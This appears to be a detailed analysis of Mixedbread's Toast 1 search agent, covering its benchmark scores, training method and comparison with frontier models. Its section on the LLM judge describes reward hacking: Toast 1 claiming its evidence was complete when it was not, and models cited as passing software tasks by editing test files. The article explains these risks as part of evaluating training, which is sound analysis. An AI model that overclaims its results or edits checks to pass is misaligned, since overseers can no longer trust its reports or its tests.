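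GPT-4.1 answered 93.5 per cent of the questions correctly when it was given the right documents, but only 35.4 per cent when it had to find them with Qwen3-Embed-8B, and 14.6 per cent with BM25. GPT-5 reached 70.1 per cent with Qwen3-Embed-8B, so GPT-4.1's problem was partly how it searched. GPT-4.1 issued about nine searches per question, while GPT-5 issued 22. GPT-4.1's results are the best argument in these experiments for a specialised search agent, because it used the evidence very well once it had it.

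The harness also made a large difference. Letting the agent read full documents improved its score far more than switching from one late-interaction engine to another. In the basic harness for BrowseComp-Plus, the agent scored 80.0 per cent with Mixedbread Search and 79.5 per cent with Reason-ModernColBERT, both late-interaction engines, while Qwen3-Embed-8B trailed Mixedbread Search by eight points. When the agent could also open the full document behind a search result, its score with Mixedbread Search rose to 90.48 per cent.

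On OfficeQA Pro, Mixedbread kept the model and reasoning effort the same and changed only the search tools. Codex scored higher with Mixedbread Search than with its default tools, made 17 tool calls instead of 35, and took 2.4 minutes per question instead of 3.6. Still, it got more than a third of the questions wrong even with the right documents. When Codex used its default tools, they accounted for nine of the 44 points it lost. Search therefore didn't cause most of the errors on these questions, although Shakir argued in the talk that search has improved much more slowly than reasoning.

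### Why agents write keyword fragments

A good engine can still get bad queries. While benchmarking, Mixedbread saw an agent search for a Senate hearing with a query that began "Senator woman questions billionaires, not a company" and continued with phrases such as "thank you staff". The agent seems to have been guessing words from the transcript. That can work with BM25, which only needs some of the words to match. An engine built for sentences has to infer who questioned whom and how the thanks are related. A clearer query would have been "A female senator questions billionaires at a hearing and then thanks the staff".

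Shakir blames habits from other kinds of search. Coding agents learn to use grep, which works best when they guess the exact string in a file. Web search tools encourage short keyword queries like those people type. He adds that BEIR and NanoBEIR, two common retrieval benchmarks, contain many queries built around names, which favours BM25.

Shakir gave no measurements to separate these causes, but Meng and colleagues saw the same habit in two open models. One searched for a football match with the query '"90+7" attendance 61700'. Both models had learned to search the web during training, which fits part of Shakir's explanation.

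Hanna Lichtenberg described five choices in Mixedbread's harness that are meant to produce better queries. Two are the initial search and the rule that the agent must state what evidence it needs before it writes a query. The harness also keeps semantic search and exact matching in separate tools. The prompt asks for "one concise sentence describing what it wants to find" rather than a search query, because asking for a query might lead the agent back to writing keywords. The agent also sees examples of good queries and of questions divided into parts. In addition to these choices, Mixedbread rewarded well-phrased queries when it trained Toast 1.

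Lichtenberg didn't report how much each choice helps. Meng and colleagues offer some evidence for having the agent state what it needs. In their experiment, a language model rewrote the agent's queries as questions before the search. Given only the query `"61,880" football attendance`, it produced a useless question, "What is the football attendance number 61,880?" When it also had the agent's latest reasoning, it wrote "What football match had an attendance of 61,880?" The reasoning included what the agent was looking for, which the query had left out. *AgentIR* (2026) also notes that search engines normally receive only an agent's query, without the reasoning behind it.

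The best way to phrase a query depends on the search engine. Rewriting queries using the reasoning raised the share of correct answers from 41.7 to 45.9 per cent with Qwen3-Embed-8B. With BM25, the share fell slightly, from 57.2 to 55.7 per cent, and recall fell from 61.6 to 58.3.

The researchers didn't test rewritten queries with late interaction. Rewriting may help it less than it helps single-vector search, since ColBERTv2 did fairly well with the original keyword queries. Full-sentence queries also don't guarantee that semantic search will work best. In *SAGE* (2026), a study of search in scientific literature, an agent called SearchR1-32B wrote its queries in natural language, and BM25 still did much better on questions with short answers.

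### Does Toast 1 work with any backend?

Mixedbread says Toast 1 works with different search engines, and there is good evidence that it is compatible with them. A developer can define almost any search function as a tool, and Toast 1 will call it and read the results. Mixedbread's guide includes complete code for a BM25 tool. Toast 1 also supports MCP, a standard way to connect models to outside services, so it can use search tools that run elsewhere.

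The guide also shows how to adapt the queries. Toast 1 normally writes whole questions, which are the wrong style for BM25, so the guide uses the BM25 tool's description to instruct the model to send keywords, such as "jordan international goals caps". Mixedbread says such instructions improved retrieval considerably in custom tools, but gives no figures.

Mixedbread's announcement says that "thorough testing" showed Toast 1 to be competitive with frontier models under similar conditions, whichever index it used, but Mixedbread published no scores from those tests. In all three of its retrieval benchmarks, Toast 1 runs on Mixedbread Search. Prime Intellect also says that Toast 1 can use other backends, although it was trained on Mixedbread's, but gives no results for them.

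Toast 1 would probably find less on a weaker engine, as other agents do. GPT-5 lost 14 points on BrowseComp-Plus when Chen and colleagues replaced Qwen3-Embed-8B with BM25, even though it searched slightly more often. Toast 1 usually has only a few rounds to recover from poor results. A developer's own backend may also lack the summaries, metadata filters or pattern matching that Toast 1 learned to use.

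But Mixedbread's claim is relative, so Toast 1 would remain competitive if GPT-5.6 Sol lost just as much on the same engine. Toast 1 might lose more, because Mixedbread trained it on one search engine while general-purpose models have had to work with many. Chen and colleagues list as an open question how well a search agent trained with one search tool performs with another.

This would be fairly easy to test for Toast 1, because the questions and documents of BrowseComp-Plus are public, as is the code of Mixedbread's harness. Someone could put the documents in a BM25 index and a single-vector index, run Toast 1 and GPT-5.6 Sol on both, and compare their nDCG@10 with their scores on Mixedbread Search.

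## How was Toast 1 trained?

Mixedbread started from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open-weight model that Alibaba's Qwen team released in April 2026. It first had the model learn from a larger one, then had it practise searching and scored each attempt. Most of what is public about the training comes from a talk by Hanna Lichtenberg and Aamir Shakir, published by AI Engineer. They gave it before the release, and some details had changed by August. The agent in the talk could run four searches per round and got ten chunks from each, whereas Toast 1 can make eight calls and gets five chunks per search.

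### The base model

The base model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, has 35 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. It uses only about 3 billion of them for each token, while an ordinary "dense" model uses all of its parameters. This is possible because the model is a mixture of experts. A router sends each token to eight of 256 small networks, called experts, and one additional expert processes every token, according to *Qwen3.6-35B-A3B*, the model's page on the hosting company DeepInfra's site.

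A language model needs roughly two arithmetic operations per active parameter to process a token, so this model needs about 6 billion, compared with 70 billion for a dense model of the same size. The computer also fetches less data from memory for each token, and those fetches often limit how fast a model generates text. Both savings matter for Toast 1, which spent 84 per cent of the employment search generating text. At DeepInfra's prices of 10 cents per million input tokens and 95 cents per million output tokens, running the base model on as many tokens as that search used would cost just over one cent.

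All 35 billion parameters still have to stay in memory, because any expert may be used for the next token. This is less of a problem for a hosted service, where many customers share the same machines.

Prime Intellect says Mixedbread chose this model because it already performed well, had an architecture well suited to optimisation, and had wide community support. The model was better at coding than at search. In Alibaba Cloud's published results, it scored 51.5 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests command-line work, up from its predecessor's 40.5. On WideSearch, which tests broad information gathering on the web, its score rose only from 59.1 to 60.1, still below the 66.4 of an older dense model with 27 billion parameters. If Shakir is right that coding habits lead agents to write poor search queries, this model needed considerable retraining to search well.

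Toast 1 uses neither the base model's ability to read images nor its thinking mode.

### Learning from a larger model

The first stage was supervised fine-tuning with a larger language model as the teacher. Mixedbread hasn't described the procedure. Usually the teacher carries out many searches, and the smaller model learns to predict what the teacher wrote at each step:

loss = −Σ log p(token | everything before it), summed over the tokens the teacher wrote

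If the model gives the teacher's next token a probability of 0.5, that token adds 0.69 to the loss; at a probability of 0.9, it adds 0.11. Training adjusts the parameters to lower the total loss, so the model becomes more likely to write the queries and tool calls that the teacher wrote. Developers normally leave the search results out of the loss because the model only reads them.

A model that imitates a teacher quickly learns the format of the tools and a sensible order of work. But it also picks up the teacher's bad habits, including keyword queries if the teacher writes them, and it sees few examples of how to recover from its own mistakes. For example, a large teacher may never send a badly formatted date, so its searches don't show how to respond to the resulting error message.

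### Learning from its own searches

In the second stage, on-policy reinforcement learning, the model ran searches itself and received a reward for each run. "On-policy" means that the runs come from the model in training, so it can learn from the mistakes it actually makes. Mixedbread hasn't named its algorithm, but many current ones have the model try the same question several times and compare the results:

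advantage = reward of a run − average reward of all runs on that question

Training then makes the model more likely to repeat what it wrote in runs with a positive advantage, and less likely to repeat what it wrote in the others. If all the runs get the same reward, the model learns nothing from that question.

Mixedbread's reward has two parts. The retrieval reward scores the final list on recall, nDCG, and a language model's assessment of whether the chunks are relevant and plausibly ordered. The trajectory reward, also from a language model, scores the search that led to the list on tool choice, efficiency, whether the queries are natural sentences, and whether the agent explored too little or too much.

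Recall offsets the heavy weight that nDCG gives to the top of the list. If two chunks are relevant, a list with them at ranks 9 and 10 scores 0.36 on nDCG and 1 on recall, while a list with one in first place and the other missing scores 0.61 and 0.5. If the two measures counted equally, the first list would score higher, 1.36 to 1.11. Mixedbread hasn't published how it weights them.

Both measures also depend on someone labelling the relevant chunks beforehand, and these labels are rarely complete. For *OBLIQ-Bench*, a set of unusually difficult search tasks, Tchuindjo, Shah and Khattab (2026) had a language model check for relevant tweets that the original labels had missed. The average number of relevant tweets per question rose from 9.8 to 14.0. One embedding model, Gemini Embedding 2, saw its nDCG@10 rise from 0.068 to 0.132 even though its rankings hadn't changed. A judge that reads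 the chunks can credit evidence that nobody labelled.

### Why a good list is not enough

Suppose the model makes two separate attempts to find evidence on whether the salesperson's customer will renew. In run A, it finds the project name in the meeting notes, then uses a full-sentence query to search for what the engineers promised on that project and looks up the invoices at the same time. In run B, it sends 16 overlapping keyword queries and finds the Slack thread with the last one. Both runs return the notes, the invoices and the thread in the same order.

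A reward based only on the list would give both runs the same score, so neither would have an advantage. The model would be as likely to repeat the lucky search as the good one. Adding a score for the search path, at half the weight of the list, separates them (all the scores are invented):

| Run | List | Search path | Total | Advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.45 | +0.15 |
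| B | 1.0 | 0.3 | 1.15 | −0.15 |

Giving the path too much weight would teach the model to search tidily but find less. A third run might search as neatly as run A but stop early, scoring only 0.5 for its list. At half weight, its total is 0.95, below run B's. If the path counted as much as the list, the third run would score 1.4 and run B only 1.3. With these scores, the third run overtakes run B once the path counts for more than five-sixths as much as the list.

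The training discourages both too little exploration and too much. A simple penalty for every call would teach the model to stop after its first search, while a reward for finding everything would encourage it to keep searching. Excessive searching is common among agents. *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026), which introduced the document benchmark MADQA, found that the best agents matched human searchers in accuracy but relied on brute force and got stuck in unproductive loops.

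### What the judge can get wrong

Confident writing by the agent may sway the judge that reads it. In the employment search, Toast 1 wrote that its evidence was complete, although it had found numbers of jobs, not rates. A judge that accepted this claim would reward the agent for stopping too soon. Over thousands of runs, such rewards could train the model to claim that its evidence is complete whether or not it is.

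The judge also can't easily tell what the agent missed, because the record of a run doesn't show documents that the searches didn't return. Three searches may be enough for one collection and too few for another. A judge that favors full sentences too strongly might also mark down a sensible grep for an invoice number, though the separate criterion for tool choice should help with that.

Prime Intellect's *Scaling Agentic RL* describes two kinds of grading error when models train on software tasks. Some models pass by cheating, for example by editing a test file. Others fix the problem correctly but fail because the test expects a particular error message. Toast 1 writes much of the text that the judge grades, though it has no test file to edit.

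Developers can measure a judge's reliability by comparing its verdicts with people's. MADQA refined its judge against human verdicts until agreement reached a kappa of 0.88, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. That figure excludes the easy half of the cases, in which the answer matched exactly. But MADQA's judge compares short answers with known correct ones. Deciding whether an agent explored enough is harder, and Mixedbread hasn't reported how often its judge agrees with people.

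### Training in the harness that customers use

Mixedbread trained Toast 1 with software from Prime Intellect. One part, the verifiers library, separates the tasks and their scoring from the harness that attempts the tasks. According to Prime Intellect's *verifiers v1*, the harness sends requests to an intermediate server, which passes them to the model and records the exact tokens it returns and their probabilities. Mixedbread could therefore connect its existing harness without rewriting it.

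The exact record is needed because reinforcement learning changes the probabilities of the particular tokens the model wrote, and the same text can sometimes be split into tokens in more than one way. Pruning adds a complication, because after Toast 1 deletes chunks with prune_context, the conversation it reads no longer simply continues the earlier one. The verifiers library can store a run as several branches and train on each separately, with the context the model had at the time. Prime Intellect describes this for agents that summarise their context or call sub-agents, but it should work for pruning too.

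The other part, prime-rl, updates the model. *PRIME-RL*, a paper on the framework, describes it as open-source, asynchronous software for training agents that use tools over several turns. In asynchronous training, some processors keep generating runs while others update the parameters, so one slow search doesn't delay the rest. But some runs then come from a slightly older version of the model, so the training is only approximately on-policy.

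Mixedbread trained Toast 1 in its own harness, so the company could teach the model the limits of the hosted service. According to its documentation, Mixedbread trained the model to work within a limited number of turns, and the hosted tools return the same number of results as they did in training. Without a turn limit in training, the agent might learn to save an important search for a turn that the hosted service never allows. The general-purpose models that Mixedbread compares with Toast 1 were not trained in that harness.

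### An early result on congressional hearings

In the talk, Lichtenberg reported one score for the unfinished agent, an nDCG@10 of 0.4 on the Congress Hearings task of OBLIQ-Bench. The task has 254 questions and 213,650 passages from hearing transcripts. Each question describes one exchange as someone might vaguely remember it, for example by its emotional tone or a rhetorical move, without names, dates or quotations. Only one passage is correct for each question. The agent earns 1 point for ranking it first, 0.63 for second and 0.29 for tenth, so an average of 0.4 means the agent placed the correct passage in the top ten for at least 40 per cent of the questions.

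Tchuindjo and colleagues tested several search methods on the task, and *OBLIQ-IR* (2026) later added a search model trained for this kind of query:

| System | nDCG@10 |
| --- | --- |
| BM25 | 0.000 |
| Gemini Embedding 2 | 0.059 |
| LateOn, a small late-interaction model | 0.083 |
| GPT-5.2 agent, searching with Gemini Embedding 2 | 0.183 |
| OBLIQ-IR with a reranker | 0.281 |
| Mixedbread's unfinished agent | 0.4 |
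| GPT-5.2 reranking a pool that includes the right passage | 0.913 |

The last row shows that GPT-5.2 usually recognises the passage when given it. The difficulty is finding the passage, which Mixedbread trained its agent to do.

Mixedbread's agent scored more than twice as high as the GPT-5.2 agent, but training may not explain all of the difference. The GPT-5.2 agent wrote one query in each of four rounds, while Mixedbread's could write up to four per round. The agents also used different search engines. Late interaction seems to suit this task, since LateOn beat Gemini Embedding 2 with only 149 million parameters. Mixedbread also used the task to demonstrate its agent during development, so it may have made design choices that happened to suit the task. The company donated API credits to the benchmark's makers. It hasn't published a Congress Hearings score for the finished Toast 1.

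### The MADQA score belongs to an earlier system

Lichtenberg also reported 93.4 per cent on MADQA, but that result came from Mixedbread's agentic search beta. Mixedbread dates the test to May 2026, three months before it released Toast 1. The score is the share of 500 questions about a collection of 800 PDFs that Gemini 3.5 Flash answered correctly using the beta as its search tool.

Gemini 3 Pro already scored 88.2 per cent on this benchmark with a single call to Mixedbread Search. Only about 17 per cent of the questions in the full MADQA set need evidence from more than one page, which limits how much an agent can help. The beta scored five points higher, but it also used a different model to write the answers. According to Mixedbread's earlier comparison, people given the right pages scored 99.4 per cent.

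The beta also lost first place on the MADQA leaderboard before Toast 1 came out. Progress, a software company, had taken the top spot by 7 August, as Navarro reported in *How Progress Agentic RAG Reached #1 on the Snowflake MADQA Leaderboard* (2026).

### What Mixedbread has not disclosed

Mixedbread doesn't appear to have published a technical report on Toast 1 since the release. The most important omission is ablations, experiments that remove one ingredient at a time. Mixedbread gives no score for the base model, for the model after imitation alone, or for a version trained without the trajectory reward. The announcement's tables include a model called "Qwen", but don't give its version. It was probably a larger model, since it cost at least four times as much per query on BrowseComp-Plus as a standard Toast 1 run.

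Without these scores, readers can't tell how much of Toast 1's performance comes from training and how much from the harness and search engine. Outsiders could measure the first score themselves, because the base model's weights and the harness code are public.

Knowing which model was the teacher would also help explain how well Toast 1 searches. If it learned from a frontier model, it would be less surprising that it searches about as well as one. If the teacher was a mid-sized open model, reinforcement learning probably contributed more to its search ability.

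Prime Intellect says that Mixedbread trained on proprietary data and that Toast 1 generalises well beyond the subjects covered. Neither company has described the questions and documents or said who labelled the relevant chunks, so outsiders can't check whether the training data overlaps with the benchmarks. Prime Intellect's catalogue of ready-made tasks includes all 830 questions from BrowseComp-Plus, on which Mixedbread later tested Toast 1, but there is no sign that Mixedbread trained on them. *T-Search*, an agent built on the same base model, does disclose that its first stage used fully synthetic searches.

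The amount of computing power used is also unknown, though it need not have been enormous. Prime Intellect says it trained GLM-4.5-Air, a larger open model, on software tasks in two days using six servers with Nvidia H200 chips.

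## Does it find documents as well as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol?

On average, Toast 1 finds documents as well as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, or is too close to tell apart from them using the published scores. But GPT-5.6 Sol, at any reasoning effort, is better than Toast 1 at finding pages in a financial archive, and Claude Opus 5 is better at picking out one useful document among many misleading ones. With three fused runs, Toast 1 beats Claude Opus 5 on the financial archive test and GPT-5.6 Sol on the test with misleading documents.

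The scores come from three public benchmarks: BrowseComp-Plus, OfficeQA Pro and LongSeal. Mixedbread grades all three with nDCG@10, but each requires an agent to find something quite different.

### What the agents had to find

A typical BrowseComp-Plus question describes a person or thing through several obscure clues, and the evidence is often spread across different web pages. The questions come from BrowseComp, an OpenAI benchmark that supplies answers but no sources. Chen and colleagues had o3, an OpenAI model, search the web for pages that support each clue. Fourteen students then spent more than 400 hours checking those pages, marking the relevant passages and looking for other pages when o3's were inadequate. The final benchmark has 830 of the original 1,266 questions. Each has 6.1 evidence documents on average, of which about half contain the answer and the rest support steps towards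 it.

The researchers also needed documents that look relevant but aren't. They split each question into about seven simpler ones, ran those through Google and added the results to the collection.

Mixedbread asks for a ranking of the evidence documents, so an agent that returns only the page with the answer gets a low score. A single search finds very little. When Chen and colleagues used each whole question as a query, the embedding model Qwen3-Embed-8B scored 0.203 and BM25 scored 0.016. GPT-5.6 Sol, searching repeatedly on Mixedbread's engine, scores at least 0.775. The engine can't explain all of the difference, because Claude Haiku 4.5 scores at most 0.396 with the same one.

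A collection of 100,000 documents is small compared with the web or a large company's files. Chen and colleagues checked whether size matters by adding web pages until the collection had 9.8 million documents. The embedding models' scores fell somewhat, but the three search engines they tested still ranked in the same order.

*OfficeQA Pro* (Databricks AI Research, 2026) describes 133 questions about a single archive of 89,000 pages of US Treasury Bulletins, which go back to 1939. (Databricks is a data software company.) One question asks for a linear regression on federal income tax receipts from 1929 to 1942. In Mixedbread's version, the agent doesn't have to do the calculation, only return the pages that contain the figures. A question may need anywhere from one page to more than twenty, and 11 per cent need at least three bulletins.

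The Treasury often revises its figures, so the same statistic can appear in several bulletins with different values. Databricks found that agents often settle for the first plausible figure, even when explicitly told to find the latest one. In a ranking test, such an agent gets no credit for returning a page that looks right but isn't the labelled one. If a later bulletin repeats a figure unchanged, an agent may also get no credit for finding a page that is just as good as the labelled one.

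The third test comes from *SealQA* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), which has 254 questions for which a web search tends to bring up contradictory or unhelpful pages. Mixedbread uses the part called LongSeal, where each question comes with one helpful document and up to 50 others that seem relevant but don't give the answer. There are more than 7,600 documents in all.

In the original test, a model gets the documents in its prompt and has to answer the question, whereas Mixedbread's agents have to search for the helpful document. Their score depends only on how high they rank it, as in the Congress Hearings task. The right document can be hard to recognise. GPT-4.1 answered only 48 per cent of the questions correctly even when Pham and colleagues gave it the helpful documents and none of the misleading ones.

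Mixedbread says that it uses each benchmark's standard questions and evaluation script. That can't be quite right for OfficeQA Pro and LongSeal, because the standard score in both is the share of correct answers. Mixedbread presumably adapted them to measure nDCG@10. The relevance labels could still be the original ones, since Databricks published the source documents for each OfficeQA Pro question and Pham and colleagues marked the helpful document for each LongSeal question.

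### One search loop for every model

Mixedbread tested Toast 1 against ten other models. Each ran a full search loop on Mixedbread Search and returned a ranking. The company ran the OpenAI and Anthropic models at four reasoning effort levels each, and the others at two or three. Toast 1 has no effort setting, so the company tested it in its default and fused configurations.

The models all use the same search engine, so the scores measure how well each one uses Mixedbread Search. They don't measure the complete systems a customer would otherwise buy, where Sol might have a worse search engine but a more familiar harness.

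These are the nDCG@10 scores that Mixedbread published for Toast 1 and its two main competitors, with the mean of the three tests added:

| Model and setting | BrowseComp-Plus | OfficeQA Pro | LongSeal | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Toast 1, default | 0.805 | 0.491 | 0.682 | 0.659 |
| Toast 1, fused | 0.857 | 0.531 | 0.708 | 0.699 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, none | 0.775 | 0.552 | 0.549 | 0.625 |
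| GPT-5.6 Sol, low | 0.812 | 0.547 | 0.617 | 0.659 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, medium | 0.837 | 0.564 | 0.593 | 0.665 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high | 0.863 | 0.573 | 0.601 | 0.679 |
| Claude Opus 5, off | 0.733 | 0.472 | 0.777 | 0.661 |
| Claude Opus 5, low | 0.656 | 0.462 | 0.736 | 0.618 |
| Claude Opus 5, medium | 0.743 | 0.479 | 0.746 | 0.656 |
| Claude Opus 5, high | 0.789 | 0.492 | 0.745 | 0.675 |

Toast 1 doesn't come first on any of the tests. Its fused score on OfficeQA Pro, 0.531, is lower than Sol's worst score of 0.547. Its score on LongSeal, 0.708, is lower than Opus 5's worst score of 0.736.

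The fused configuration still has the highest mean because it scores well on all three tests. It comes second on each when compared with Sol and Opus 5 at high effort. Sol ranks ninth of twelve on LongSeal in Mixedbread's ranking, and Opus 5 is well behind on BrowseComp-Plus.

Toast 1's default configuration beats 12 of the 24 scores from Sol and Opus 5, and the fused configuration beats 15. "Matching or outperforming" therefore fairly describes the fused configuration's average, but it is wrong for some kinds of documents. The default configuration is about level with Sol at low effort and with Opus 5 when its reasoning is off, and slightly behind both at high effort. Mixedbread describes the chart more carefully, writing that Toast 1 "matches or approaches" the best frontier results.

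The test that most resembles a user's own documents is a better guide to choosing a model than the average score. The salesperson's question about renewal, whose clues are scattered across notes, invoices and Slack, is most like BrowseComp-Plus. An accountant who needs the final version of a figure that changed four times has a problem more like OfficeQA Pro, and would do better with Sol.

### The cheaper models

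Some cheaper models also beat Toast 1 on individual tests. GPT-5.6 Terra scores 0.541 on OfficeQA Pro, higher than even Toast 1's fused configuration. GPT-5.6 Luna narrowly beats the default configuration on the same test with 0.498, and Qwen narrowly beats it on LongSeal with 0.691.

None of them does this consistently. Kimi K3 at maximum effort has the highest mean of the models other than Toast 1, Sol and Opus 5, at 0.612, compared with 0.659 for Toast 1's default configuration. Mixedbread says Toast 1 comfortably outperforms Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2. That is clearly true on BrowseComp-Plus, but Kimi K3 is only 0.018 behind on OfficeQA Pro.

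The evidence is stronger for the more modest role that Mixedbread recommends to developers, replacing Luna, Terra, Claude Haiku or Claude Sonnet as a sub-agent. Terra has the highest mean of those four, 0.600 at low effort. A developer who now uses one of them for searching could expect better rankings from Toast 1 on most collections, as long as the search engine is Mixedbread's.

### Prime Intellect's higher averages

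Prime Intellect reports that Toast 1 scores 0.69 to 0.73 "averaged across the three benchmarks". The scores in Mixedbread's table average 0.66 to 0.70, about 0.03 lower. Weighting each benchmark by its number of questions doesn't explain the difference, because that gives 0.745 to 0.791.

Prime Intellect may have used results from an earlier round of testing. It doesn't list the frontier models' scores alongside Toast 1's, so readers can't tell whether theirs are higher by the same amount. Mixedbread's means are safer to use because anyone can calculate them from the table.

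### Which differences could be chance?

Mixedbread publishes no error bars. It also gives no scores for individual questions, from which others could work them out. A rough estimate is still possible, because the uncertainty depends mostly on the number of questions:

margin ≈ 2 · s / √n

Here n is the number of questions and s is the standard deviation, across questions, of the difference between two agents' scores. If two agents are equally good, the gap between their overall scores should stay within this margin about 95 per cent of the time.

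The true value of s is unknown, but 0.3 is a plausible guess for scores that run from 0 to 1. With 133 questions, the margin is then 2 × 0.3 / 11.5, or about 0.05. Here are Toast 1's leads and deficits against Sol and Opus 5 at high effort, next to margins calculated in this way:

| Test | Margin | Default against Sol | Default against Opus 5 | Fused against Sol | Fused against Opus 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
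| BrowseComp-Plus | ±0.02 | −0.059 | +0.016 | −0.006 | +0.068 |
| OfficeQA Pro | ±0.05 | −0.083 | −0.002 | −0.042 | +0.039 |
| LongSeal | ±0.04 | +0.081 | −0.063 | +0.107 | −0.037 |
| Mean of the three | ±0.02 | −0.020 | −0.016 | +0.020 | +0.024 |

All four differences in the means are about the size of the margin or smaller, so they don't show that either configuration of Toast 1 is better or worse than the frontier models at high effort. Mixedbread's phrase "in the same league" fits these numbers better than "outperforming".

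Several differences on individual tests are too large to be due to chance. A single run of Toast 1 does worse than Sol on BrowseComp-Plus and OfficeQA Pro, and better on LongSeal. The fused configuration clearly beats Opus 5 on BrowseComp-Plus.

Sol's lead over the fused configuration on OfficeQA Pro is less certain. At high effort the lead is within the margin of error, but Sol is also ahead at the other three effort levels. The four results aren't independent, because the same model answered the same 133 questions each time. Sol is probably better on this test, but it's hard to say by how much.

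### When more reasoning doesn't help

Scores often go up and down as reasoning effort increases, rather than rising steadily. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 both score higher with reasoning off than at low effort on all three tests, which is unlikely to be noise. Both were also cheaper and faster at low effort than with reasoning off, probably because the low setting makes them search less. If so, "off" isn't really the lowest-effort setting.

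The smaller reversals, such as Sol's on LongSeal (0.617 at low effort, 0.593 at medium and 0.601 at high), may well be chance. Another possible explanation is that a model that reasons for longer over misleading pages is misled more by them. Pham and colleagues suggest this after finding that extra reasoning brought no reliable improvement on their questions. The accuracy of OpenAI's o4-mini fell from 6.3 per cent at low effort to 5.4 at medium and 4.5 at high. The idea is plausible, but those figures hardly establish it, because the test had only 111 questions and o4-mini went from seven right answers to six to five.

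More effort helps on BrowseComp-Plus. When Chen and colleagues raised the small open model gpt-oss-20b from low to high effort, it answered 34.6 per cent of the questions correctly instead of 13.4, and searched 24 times per question instead of twice. Sol's score also rises with each step, from 0.775 to 0.863, with no sign of levelling off. Sol now leads the fused configuration by only 0.006, but it might well widen that lead at the two higher settings that Mixedbread left out. Those settings would be less likely to help Sol catch up on LongSeal.

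Mixedbread's rankings use each model's best setting on each test, so Opus 5 appears with reasoning off on LongSeal and at high effort on the other two. This slightly favors the frontier models, because a customer can't choose the best setting after seeing the scores. Even so, Sol averages 0.684 and Opus 5 averages 0.686, both below the fused configuration's 0.699.

### Three runs against one

Toast 1 comes out ahead on average only in its fused configuration. This is the weakest part of the comparison, because Mixedbread gave every other model only one run per question.

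Fusion adds 0.053 to Toast 1's score on BrowseComp-Plus, 0.041 on OfficeQA Pro and 0.026 on LongSeal, raising its mean score by 0.040. Sol at high effort would need half that gain to draw level.

Databricks used OfficeQA Pro to test a related method, in which an agent answers each question several times and the most common answer is chosen. This brought modest but consistent gains, which levelled off for the stronger agents. That suggests Sol would gain less from fusion than Toast 1 does, especially on BrowseComp-Plus, where Sol already scores 0.863.

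Results from *SealQA* suggest that frontier models could gain more. When Pham and colleagues gave o4-mini five attempts at each of their hardest questions, at least one attempt was right for 16.2 per cent of them, three times the model's usual accuracy at the same effort. Separate runs of one model can evidently find very different things. But fusion captures only part of this benefit, because it tends to rank a document low when only one run found it.

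Comparing three runs of Toast 1 with one run of Sol is reasonable for someone with a fixed budget, since the three runs still cost much less. Single runs are the better test of which model searches better, and on those Toast 1's mean is 0.659, against 0.679 for Sol and 0.675 for Opus 5 at high effort. A buyer can't tell from Mixedbread's headline that the best quality and the best price belong to different configurations.

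### A harness that only Toast 1 had practised in

Toast 1 used Mixedbread's harness and search engine throughout its reinforcement learning. In the test, the other models had to work out from the instructions how to use the tools and what kind of query works best with the engine.

A harness can suit one model much better than another. When Chen and colleagues gave agents a tool for opening whole documents, GPT-4.1's accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus rose from 35.4 to 43.6 per cent, while that of Qwen3-32B, which seldom used the tool, rose only from 10.4 to 11.7. A similar option added ten points in Mixedbread's March test of its search engine, so the effects can be larger than most of the gaps between Toast 1 and the frontier models.

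Models also differ in which tools they use most. In Databricks' tests, Claude Opus 4.6 made 65 per cent of its tool calls with a tool for reading files, while GPT-5.4 did about 90 per cent of its work through shell commands. Mixedbread doesn't list a shell among the tools in its harness. If GPT-5.6 Sol works like GPT-5.4, it had to search without the tool it would normally use most.

The form of the result may be another disadvantage. Suppose a question has six evidence documents, and Sol reads all of them but returns only the two that are enough to answer it, ranked first and second. Its DCG is 1.63 against an ideal of 3.31, so it scores 0.49, though a person would be happy with those two documents. Toast 1 is less likely to lose points this way, because it received lower rewards for incomplete lists in training.

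Still, Sol has the best score on BrowseComp-Plus, where each question has about six evidence documents, so it must have returned fairly complete lists and was clearly able to use the tools. Opus 5 leads on LongSeal, also in a harness it wasn't trained in. The harness probably lowered the frontier models' scores somewhat, but they could still search well in it.

Incomplete lists can't explain Sol's poor results on LongSeal, where only one document counts. Sol may have stopped too soon. At high effort it typically spent 12 seconds on a LongSeal question and 159 on one from BrowseComp-Plus. LongSeal is full of documents that seem to answer the question, so an agent that stops at the first convincing one will often be wrong. Instructions in the harness to check for contradictory evidence might have helped. On OfficeQA Pro, Sol searched for more than a minute, long enough to look for revised figures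 in later bulletins, while Toast 1 finished in eight to ten seconds.

### Older models had a hand in the tests

All three benchmarks were built using earlier models, which may have given some competitors a slight advantage. For BrowseComp-Plus, o3 found many of the documents that count as evidence. Sol comes from the same company as o3 and may search in similar ways.

On LongSeal, the bias would go against Sol. Pham and colleagues rewrote their hardest questions until several OpenAI models and one Meta model repeatedly failed on them. They used no Claude model, and Opus 5 now ranks first on the test while Sol ranks ninth.

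Databricks removed every question from OfficeQA Pro that agents based on Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1 both answered correctly. That made the benchmark harder for the two families of models that Mixedbread compares with Toast 1, although Sol still came first. Sol and Opus 5 are much newer than the models used to filter the questions, so all these effects are probably small, but they are another reason not to give much weight to a lead of 0.02.

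### What speaks for the comparison

Mixedbread made some choices that helped its competitors, the most generous being to let them use Mixedbread Search. Sol and Opus 5 would probably have scored lower with a weaker engine, which is what many customers who search with them use today. Toast 1 with Mixedbread Search might therefore compare better with those customers' systems than with the ones in the table.

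The company also published the scores for every effort level it tested, including those that beat Toast 1. It could have left out OfficeQA Pro, where Sol wins throughout, or shown Opus 5 only at low effort. With the full tables, readers can calculate the single-run means and see that the headline is too broad.

The choice of tests is also reasonable. Other researchers wrote the questions, and the three collections have little in common, so it would be hard to score well on all of them with a trick that works on only one kind of document. Of the three models, Toast 1 has the scores that vary least across the collections.

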